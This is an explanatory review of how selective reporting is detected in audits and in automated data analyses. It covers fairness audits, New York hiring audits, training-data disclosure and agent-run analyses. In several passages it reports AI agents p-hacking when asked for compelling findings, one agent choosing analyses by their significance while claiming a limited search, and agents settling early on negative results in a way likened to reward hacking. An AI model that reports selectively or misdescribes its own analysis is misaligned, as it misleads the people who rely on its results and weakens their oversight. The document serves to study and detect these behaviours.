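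Daley and colleagues all work at Meta, and companies have little incentive to invent failures of their own products, so the account is credible. However, Daley and colleagues give no count of sessions and don't say whether anyone launched a product because of such an analysis. Meta now checks completed sessions for searches of this kind.

### Agents that gave up attractive claims

Agents with room to select don't always use it to get an impressive result. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, and striking positive findings usually help a paper meet that standard.

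Both agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them when tests did not support them. One was studying how a model's personality traits change with training. It abandoned its planned main finding after an early test found no effect. It then adopted a second claim, which was overturned when it ran a fairer comparison with a rival method. The other agent was looking for a way to detect when new data no longer resemble a model's training data, and concluded that its ideas did not work. Results from a second model seemed to reverse this finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and logs and found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion.

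These two projects are good evidence that agents don't always p-hack to get a publishable result. But nobody told the agents which answer to prefer, so the findings don't contradict the experiments in which prompts specified a preferred answer.

The negative results were also unsound, because the agents had rejected their hypotheses using small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' two papers and rejected both. One of these researchers, David Africa, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". Some of the study's collaborators likened settling so early on a negative result to reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task as intended. More data might have changed the conclusions, and both agents could have run further tests, since each finished with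 more than half of its budget for model use unspent.

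## Auditing training and test data for selection

An audit can be as unsound as the research agents' hand-picked tests if the wrong person chooses its sample, so a reader should first check who chose it.

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical audit arrangement with three parties. A company holds all the records of its system's decisions and submits some of them to an auditor, who calculates the required scores from this sample alone. A supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator, can demand the full records and check whether the sample was representative. Without that check, the auditor judges the company only on evidence the company chose.

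The auditor can reduce the company's influence either by drawing the sample from the full records or by comparing what the company submits with data the company doesn't control.

### What an honest sample would show

Suppose a lender approves 30% of the women who apply and 50% of the men. The disparate impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher one) is 0.6. Auditors often treat 0.8 as the minimum, following a rule of thumb that US employment regulators call the four-fifths rule.

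The lender submits the records of 500 women and 500 men. Even a random sample will rarely show exactly 0.6. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about

√(0.7/(0.3 × 500) + 0.5/(0.5 × 500)) ≈ 0.08

so 95% of random samples will show a ratio between about 0.51 and 0.70. Fewer than one in a thousand will reach 0.8. If the lender's sample shows 0.8, the authority has good reason to ask how the lender chose it.

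Small samples make this check much weaker. With 50 women and 50 men, the range is about 0.36 to 1.0, and roughly one random sample in eight will reach 0.8.

An authority that can do this calculation already knows the true ratio, so it doesn't need the sample to judge the lender's decisions. The calculation helps it judge whether the lender chose the sample honestly. A suspicious sample doesn't prove deceit, though, because the lender may have carelessly sent the records that were easiest to export.

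### Tests of representativeness

A sample can have the right ratio and still differ from the full records in other ways. Statisticians have several measures for comparing whole distributions:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as the shares of applicants below each income level.
- The Wasserstein distance is how far the values in one distribution would have to move, on average, to match the other.
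- The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes, on a logarithmic scale.
- Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of many functions of the data at once.

The authority can decide how large a distance is suspicious by drawing many random samples, each the same size as the submission, from the full records and measuring how far each is from the whole. It then questions a submission that is further away than 95% of them. One randomly drawn submission in 20 will fail this test by chance, and if the authority runs several tests, more will fail at least one.

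The tests work poorly on small samples, for the same reason the check on the ratio does. They also compare only what the records contain. More seriously, Lafargue and colleagues showed that a company can choose a sample that passes these tests and still misrepresents its system. A failed test is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a pass is weak evidence that the company chose its sample fairly.

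### When the auditor draws the sample

An auditor who draws a random sample from a company's full records doesn't have to trust the company's choice of data. But the full records may themselves be selective, like Rotterdam's files on past investigations, and a random sample of them would be just as skewed.

A company can also change its system once the audit is over. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room this leaves. They imagine a company that must keep its decisions for everybody in the auditor's sample but can change all the others. As their measure of unfairness they use the difference between two groups' approval rates. Even if the auditor chooses the sample as well as possible, the company can widen that difference by at least

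(N − B) / s

where N is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if the company reversed them, B is the number of people the auditor can check, and s is the size of the larger group. If B is larger than N, the bound is zero.

Suppose the lender has 1,000 female and 1,000 male applicants, and it approved 300 of the women and rejected 500 of the men. The gap in approval rates is 20 percentage points. Reversing any of these 800 decisions would widen the gap, so N is 800. If an auditor checks 200 of these 800 people, the gap could still be widened by (800 − 200)/1,000, or 60 percentage points. A random sample of 100 women and 100 men would include only about 80 of the 800, so the gap could still be widened by about 72 points.

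These are worst cases, because they assume a company that wants to discriminate as much as it can and a model flexible enough to treat every applicant separately. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to ordinary logistic regressions and neural networks, the gap widened by less than the bound. The calculation also assumes that the auditor comes only once. If the auditor later draws new records from the decisions the system is actually making, the company can't know in advance which ones it has to keep fair. (The Arena's rule against releasing a different model from the one tested addresses the same risk.)

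### Comparing a submission with independent data

For published benchmark results, Komiyama and Maehara proposed an inspector who repeats the comparison on other datasets. The inspector draws these at random from the population the author could have used, runs both methods on them, and calculates

z = (published average − inspector's average) / √(1/n + 1/m)

where the averages are the new method's advantage over the old one, in standard deviations, and n and m are the numbers of datasets the author and the inspector used. If z is above 1.645, the inspector concludes that the author's choice was biased, at a 5% risk of accusing an honest author. With five datasets each, the published average has to be about 1.04 standard deviations higher than the inspector's.

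The researchers tested this kind of inspection on their own cherry-picked comparison of logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees. The inspector drew five datasets at random in each of 1,000 trials and detected the bias in 959. However, the comparison used the best five of 66 datasets, which is an extreme selection, and a milder one would be harder to detect. The inspector also needs a fair list of datasets to draw from.

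Komiyama and Maehara considered a stricter significance test that assumes the author reported the best results. This needs no new experiments, but someone has to guess how many datasets the author chose from, and the test would reject many real improvements. The inspector's method rejects fewer real improvements but takes more work.

A similar comparison can help when an auditor tests a live system. Companies often give auditors a special interface, which they could connect to a fairer model than the one their customers get. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that an auditor with no other source can't detect this with any number of questions. They propose comparing some of the answers with those that ordinary users receive.

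One simulated audit examined a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model's disparate impact ratio for women and men was 0.24. On the audit interface, the simulated company reversed 32% of the unfavourable answers for women, which raised the ratio there to 0.8. The auditor set aside 127 of 750 queries for comparisons. It didn't know the users' gender and guessed it from the endings of their first names, which worked 94.2% of the time. Wrong guesses alone would produce about seven mismatches, and the auditor would become suspicious at around a dozen. With this split of queries, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

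The second source can therefore be imperfect, as long as the auditor knows roughly how imperfect it is. That estimate must not come from the company, which could hide real mismatches by exaggerating how many to expect.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite a real case from the 2024 European Parliament elections, when TikTok's official data interface differed from its public one. Such differences justify further questions but don't prove manipulation, since a faulty interface could also cause them.

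An auditor can also use a private collection of cases with known correct answers, as *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes. The answers have to be close to the truth, and good ones are expensive to get. Keeping the collection secret also matters, because a company that knows what is in it can prepare for the audit.

### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools every year and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, race and combination of the two by dividing that group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

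The auditor doesn't have to select the sample. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify how auditors get access to a tool or what evidence they collect. Auditors normally use records from employers' past use of the tool, and may pool records from several employers. If there are too few records, they may use "test data", which the rules define only as data that isn't historical.

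Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits and found 116, in 44 reports published up to November 2024. Three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. They couldn't tell which the rest used. In some cases auditors had produced the "test data" with a random number generator, so the results didn't measure how the tool treats applicants.

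An employer can rely on a pooled audit that contains little or none of its own data, and readers usually couldn't tell how much data the employer had contributed. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same analyses of one vendor's tools. The rules allow this, but employers can use the same tool with different cut-off scores, so a pooled result may not apply to any of them.

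At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with an earlier study of 13 reports, which found that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. Those reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each, so a report with 96% of its ratios above 0.8 would still have about one below it.

The ratios also leave out applicants whose race or sex the employer doesn't know. This affected 83% of the audits, and in several of them the applicants left out far outnumbered those included. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, its impact ratio is 0.8. If another 50 women applied without stating their sex and the tool rejected them all, counting them lowers the women's rate to 40 in 150 and the ratio to 0.53. If the tool selected them all, the ratio rises to 1.2.

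Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to a single group, which is an unlikely extreme. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, 28% could have been. Employers must report how many applicants they left out, but they may omit the ratios of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

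For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. The other employers haven't necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely decide the outcome, such as one whose score counts for more than any other criterion. Two companies can therefore use the same software and only one may need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their tools.

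The published audits may therefore be a selected sample too. An earlier version of the same study covered 267 employers, and its researchers reasoned that employers were more likely to post favourable audits and withhold the others, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Employers have a real incentive to do this because a bad result exposes them to lawsuits, which can cost far more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 a day. But nobody has seen the withheld audits, so the size of this effect is unknown.

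Even an audit of every applicant can miss disparities if it looks only at the final result. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired. That difference was not statistically significant, and a New York-style audit would have ended there. Stage-by-stage records revealed five disparities, including ratios of 0.79 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time ones. The overall figures looked fair without anyone hiding cases, because they combined jobs and stages in which men and women fared differently.

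New York has also done little to enforce its law. In December 2025, the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city agency had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). The agency has since become more aggressive in general, which WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) attributes to a new commissioner, more money and more staff. Better enforcement would probably produce more published audits, but it wouldn't change who supplies the data.

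### What developers must disclose about training data

Auditors of hiring tools mostly look at decisions. To find selection in training data, auditors need to know something about what the developer put in, and lawmakers have begun to require developers to disclose it.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. In the European Commission's template, developers list their main data collections and, for text gathered from the web, the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

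Article 10 of the same Act regulates the training and test data of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and developers must examine it for biases, but the article does not require them to publish it. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

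Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of examples, the collection period, and whether they cleaned the data or used synthetic data.

These summaries can reveal a crude imbalance, such as training data that is almost entirely in English, but not which documents a developer kept from each source. Two developers could truthfully list Tulu 2.5, the preference dataset used in the experiments with hidden traits, even if one trained on a random part of it and the other on the pairs that best promote sycophancy.

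A list of domains would also fail to reveal most of the Chinese state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues traced, because little of it came from known government or news sites. Rotterdam could have accurately described its training data as records of past investigations without mentioning the tips that prompted many of them. A summary would need to include the rule for choosing cases and, preferably, a comparison with the cases left out.

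### Tracing sycophancy through training data

Researchers with access to the training data can measure what a summary leaves out. Yang, Zehr and colleagues used this access in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026) to find out where language models learn sycophancy. Many researchers blame preference data, since people often prefer replies that agree with them. The study covered three small model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, whose developers released nearly all of the data and copies of the model from each training stage.

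They first tested every copy for three kinds of sycophancy: abandoning correct answers when challenged, adopting opinions the user has stated, and giving undue validation in personal advice. After fine-tuning on example replies, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

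Three of those four increases, of 2 to 4 points, were in OLMo 3, the model whose sycophancy Blank and colleagues traced to preference pairs. The two findings are compatible if the pairs added some sycophancy to a model that already had a lot of it.

To find out which datasets were responsible, the team looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers. They took 450 questions in which a user states an opinion, recorded the activity for an answer that agrees and one that disagrees, and averaged the differences. Artificially strengthening this pattern barely changed OLMo 3 but made SmolLM3 and Tulu 3 clearly more sycophantic, which suggests that the pattern influences those two models' answers.

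They then ran samples of the training data through each model and measured how strongly the pattern appeared. In the table, zero is the average for all of a family's training data, so the scores can't be compared between families.

| Model family | Fine-tuning data | Preference data | Fine-tuning examples seen per preference example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 43 |
| OLMo 3 | 0.052 | 0.066 | 17 |
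| Tulu 3 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 7 |

The average scores were similar, but the models saw many more fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were fine-tuning datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should look for sycophancy in all their training data, not only the preference pairs.

The tests of the released copies are strong evidence that most of the sycophancy in these three families arose before preference training. The evidence against particular datasets is weaker. High-scoring texts tended to contain words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the measurement may partly detect a cheerful tone. Averages can also understate the influence of preference data, because a model learns from the difference between chosen and rejected replies, and the chosen replies scored higher in all three families. The best test would be to retrain the models without the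 suspect datasets, which the team did not do.

Some influences could not be measured from the released data. OLMo 3's largest increase in agreeing with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning, for which the developers released only prompts and rewards. Larger commercial models also wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and nobody outside the companies that built those models can inspect their preference-training data.

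This method measures a trait the auditor already suspects, whereas SALVE, described earlier, searches for one nobody has identified yet. Both require access to the training examples, and neither can show whether a developer selected those examples with the trait in mind.

### The Workado case

Regulators can act against selective training data without such access if a company makes claims that the data can't support. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company advertised more than 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude.

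Workado said it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, although customers mostly submitted marketing text. Its complaint alleged that the training material consisted only of academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT (Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025)). On non-academic text written by AI, the detector was right about 53% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

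A test on academic abstracts might well have given the detector a high score and hidden the problem, because the test data would have been selected the same way as the training data. This is only a possibility, since the FTC's account doesn't explain where the 98% came from. Testing the detector on the kind of text customers submitted was enough to expose the failure.

The FTC approved the final settlement 3–0 in August 2025. Workado may not advertise the accuracy of any AI detector unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and it must keep that evidence. It also had to notify customers and must report its compliance to the FTC. The order doesn't require Workado to retrain the detector on other text or to publish its training data.

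The FTC brought the case under a ban on deceptive business practices, which doesn't require proof of intent, so it didn't have to establish whether Workado had chosen academic text to get a good score or had used what was available. But the case depended on the accuracy figure Workado advertised. The same ban would be much harder to apply to a company that trained a detector just as narrowly but made no claims about its accuracy.

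## Auditing automated analyses for selective reporting

An auditor who suspects that a company chose its records selectively can ask for the other records. The equivalent for a data analysis is every other analysis that someone could have run on the same data, but a report usually describes only one.

A reported analysis can be sound at every step and still be an outlier among the alternatives. In the experiment with agents that held opposite beliefs, reviewers passed most of the reports from both sides.

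Reports also omit many of the choices behind the analysis they do describe. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) compared code with reports for 204 of the AI analyses that Bertran and colleagues had produced on referees and red cards, and for 19 human analyses of the same data. From the reports alone, they could recover about 64% of the decisions in the AI analysts' code and 53% of those in the human analysts'. The reports never mentioned 7% to 9% of the decisions and presumably described many others too vaguely to recover.

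### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value (m for "multiverse") to measure how extreme a reported result is. It is the chance that a different specification, drawn at random from those without major methodological errors, would give a result at least as extreme.

A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and imagines new data. It is the probability that this analysis would give a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. An m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis:

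m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

Suppose an auditor has 200 plausible analyses of one dataset, and a paper reports a strongly negative effect. Three of the 200 give an effect at least as negative. The auditor doubles that count to allow for equally extreme positive results, so m = 6/200 = 0.03. If the researchers had predicted a negative effect in advance, the auditor would not double the count, and m would be 0.015. A result in the middle of the 200 has an m-value near 1.

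With so few analyses, 0.03 is a rough estimate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.006 to 0.09, so the auditor can't be sure that the result belongs to the most extreme 5%.

A small m-value doesn't prove that a result is wrong. If most analysts make the same mistake and one avoids it, the correct analysis will be the outlier.

### The Agentic Bootstrap

Researchers seldom record the analyses they try and discard, so m-values used to be nearly impossible to calculate. Miao and colleagues estimate them with a procedure called the Agentic Bootstrap:

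1. A language model writes descriptions of researchers with opposite beliefs about the question, and one of a researcher with no stated belief.
2. Several agents work from each description, and the auditor keeps every specification they try, including those they don't report.
3. Other agents repair faulty calculations and reject specifications with major errors.
4. The auditor finds the reported result's position among the specifications that remain.

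The opposite beliefs are there on purpose, because an agent without a stated belief might never try some of the reasonable analyses.

To test whether immigration affects support for welfare, 60 agents tried about 6,000 specifications, and 4,392 were kept. This cost about $100, and the same set can be used to check every claim about that question. The middle 95% of the results ranged from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above, so the same data supported significant effects in both directions. Measured as effects on welfare support, the range was 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis, which means the choice of analysis added more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents.

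The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams that had studied the same surveys. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' set, 5% would have fallen in its most extreme 5%, and 1% in its most extreme 1%. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among statistically significant human analyses, 40% fell in the most extreme 5%, compared with 16.7% of the agents' own significant analyses. One team's estimate was 12.2 standard errors below zero, which gives a tiny p-value, but its m-value was 0.03.

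Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, and they may be right, but faulty standard errors could produce the same pattern. The m-values are based on each estimate divided by its standard error, so a team that made its standard errors too small would get a small m-value without selecting anything. Agents had repaired the standard errors in the comparison set, but the paper describes no such repair for the human analyses. The teams also contributed an average of about 21 analyses each, so a handful of unusual teams could account for much of the excess.

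### Which analyses count as plausible

The m-value depends on someone's judgment about which analyses belong in the comparison. If the auditor in the example rejects 100 of the less extreme analyses as flawed, the m-value doubles to 0.06, although the reported result is unchanged. Someone who wanted to defend or discredit a result could therefore cherry-pick the comparison set.

The agents that generate the set may also share biases. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with OpenAI's Codex instead of Claude Code, the human analyses kept nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93). Whether an analysis fell in the most extreme 5% was the same for both sets in 93% of cases. Two unrelated sets would match about 77% of the time, because most analyses are not extreme. But both models may have learned the same habits from the same textbooks and papers. About a fifth of the human analyses used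 types of statistical model that the agents never tried.

The instructions also limit the set. The agents had to vary seven kinds of choice, such as the outcome, the sample and the control variables. Balaji and colleagues object that such lists miss real decisions. When Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 decisions by their agents into a fixed list of categories, a third did not fit. Balaji's team instead builds the list from the analysts' code, with a language model grouping the choices and a person settling doubtful cases. In the red-card analyses, the team found 17 choices that at least a quarter of the analysts faced and clearly disagreed on. The choice of how to calculate standard errors best explained whether an analyst declared the hypothesis supported.

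Their software doesn't show how any single option would change a result, so reviewers can't accept or reject an option based on its effect. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) uses a stricter safeguard. For each of 324 papers, an agent fixes the list of alternative specifications before any agent estimates one. The agents that rebuild the data are not allowed to test the paper's claim, and no agent may read published criticism of the paper. These rules prevent the agents from choosing specifications by their results, but the agents' idea of a reasonable analysis can still be too narrow.

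### Replaying the agent

A reader may also want to know what the p-value would have been without the selection, because the reported one can be very misleading. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from a test without selection.

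Their correction relies on the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of what it found. They run the agent's finished code on many random parts of the data and separate the parts where the p-value is at least as small as the reported one from the rest. They then restart the agent on some parts of each kind, with the original prompt, and count how often it chooses the same analysis. From these counts they calculate

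corrected p = reported p × (chance of choosing the analysis when its p-value is this small) / (overall chance of choosing it)

If the agent chooses the analysis twice as often when the results look this good as it does overall, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. If the results don't influence its choice, the p-value stays the same.

In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate back to nearly 5%. On real data about immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its search. On minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification consistently. An agent's report that it limited its search is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it reports selectively.

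The method requires a prompt that nobody has adjusted after seeing results, and an agent that describes its analysis truthfully. The repeated runs also cost money. More importantly, the method corrects only for choices the agent made. If a person ran 20 agents and published the best result, replaying that agent would not reveal the other 19.

### Logs and code

Logs record the steps an agent took, so they can reveal selection directly. Luo and colleagues measured how much they help. They assembled 200 projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without, from the work of the two AI research systems they had tested. Where natural cases were too rare, they planted the fault by hand. The reviewer, a language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 51.4% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is close to chance. Its accuracy rose to 74.0% when it also had the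 logs and code.

| Fault | Detected: paper alone | Detected: with logs and code | False alarms: paper alone | False alarms: with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misused measure of success | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Results chosen by test score | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |

The last fault is the closest to cherry-picking. If 100 of 1,000 papers had this fault, this reviewer would correctly flag 67 of them and wrongly flag 243 of the other 900, so a person would still have to examine each flagged paper.

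Newer models seem to do better, at least on obvious cases. For *Automating ML for Science* (2026), models from three companies audited the same 40 runs and all judged every run clean. They also reliably caught cheating in five runs known to contain it. But all three could have missed something subtle in the runs they judged clean. How a system keeps its logs probably matters too. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) presents a research system that keeps structured records, and reports that AI auditors were less accurate when checking claims from two other systems, one of which left only an unstructured folder of files.

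Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for AI-generated papers. But a researcher who has run an agent 20 times can submit a complete and truthful log of the best run and omit the other 19.

Meta avoids this problem with its A/B-testing agent because it holds the records of every session. According to Daley and colleagues, Meta's audit looks for searches across measures or time periods for a significant result, exclusions made after the fact, and experiments extended after someone saw the results. Employees may search freely when looking for a fault, but a decision to launch a product should rest on measures, success criteria and a duration fixed before the experiment. The paper doesn't report how many violations the audit has found.

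### Screening runs with another model

Bertran and colleagues had an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcripts of all 4,946 runs. It passed 3,303 (67%). It rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest instruction to search for support, but also 23% of the neutral runs.

The neutral figure is high because the auditor checked for bad analysis in general, including invented results and estimates of the wrong quantity. Searching through specifications and overstating conclusions were also much more common in the runs it rejected. The rejection rate depended heavily on which model did the analysis. Under the strongest instruction, the auditor rejected 84% of the runs by Qwen3 Coder and only 32% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5, though Haiku may have searched less.

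Results still varied widely among the runs that passed. For television news, the estimates ranged from negative to positive. Because the auditor judged each run separately, it could reject bad analyses but could not detect that someone had produced many good ones and kept the most convenient.

### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect the data, so they can't try out the plan on the data first. This protection disappears when a language model produces the data, for example by sorting texts into categories. Researchers can secretly try many prompts, each within minutes, and then register the one that gave the desired result as if they had planned it in advance.

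In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose preregistering an analysis for a model that hasn't been released yet. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, then registers the prompts, settings, analysis and a precise rule for which future models are eligible. The result that counts comes from the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody can tune a prompt to that model in advance, and prompts tuned to one model often fail on the next.

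They tested this on two tasks with known answers. One was to find AI-written texts among 100 peer reviews from 2020, which they assumed were all human-written. The other was to decide which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be the later day about half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

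In the review data, 17 of the 23 hacks that worked on one model (73.9%) failed on the next, as did 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the diary data. The team also followed its own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026 and then using the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed. When the researchers imagined a cheat who registered the most promising combination, at least 60% of hacks still failed. With models from only one company, at least half did. Real effects that the researchers added to the diary data were about as easy to detect with a new model as in a repeat test with the same model.

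In the diary task, the baseline success rate was about 24%, the share of all valid combinations of model and settings that reached the 53% threshold, whether or not they had worked on the previous model. Hacks that had worked on the previous model worked again 27% of the time, so knowing that a prompt worked on the current model gave a cheat almost no advantage on the next one. In the review task, the baseline was 12% and hacks worked again 26% of the time, so some of the advantage carried over.

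The diary threshold was also very low. With 100 pairs of days, a result becomes statistically significant at 59%, and only two of the 44 hacks reached that level. The test therefore mostly covered small shifts that a researcher could not have published as significant. Thomas and colleagues chose the low threshold to detect such shifts, and acknowledge that their evidence comes from two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each.

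Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not be enough. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 combinations, and a cheat could try many more. Someone could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked. Registries make this harder. For example, AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates, and the Open Science Framework makes every plan public after a delay.

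The median wait for the next eligible model is short, at 10.3 days. But the protocol suits only studies in which a language model produces or labels the data. If an agent has written an ordinary regression on existing survey data, the registered code will give the same result whichever model runs it.
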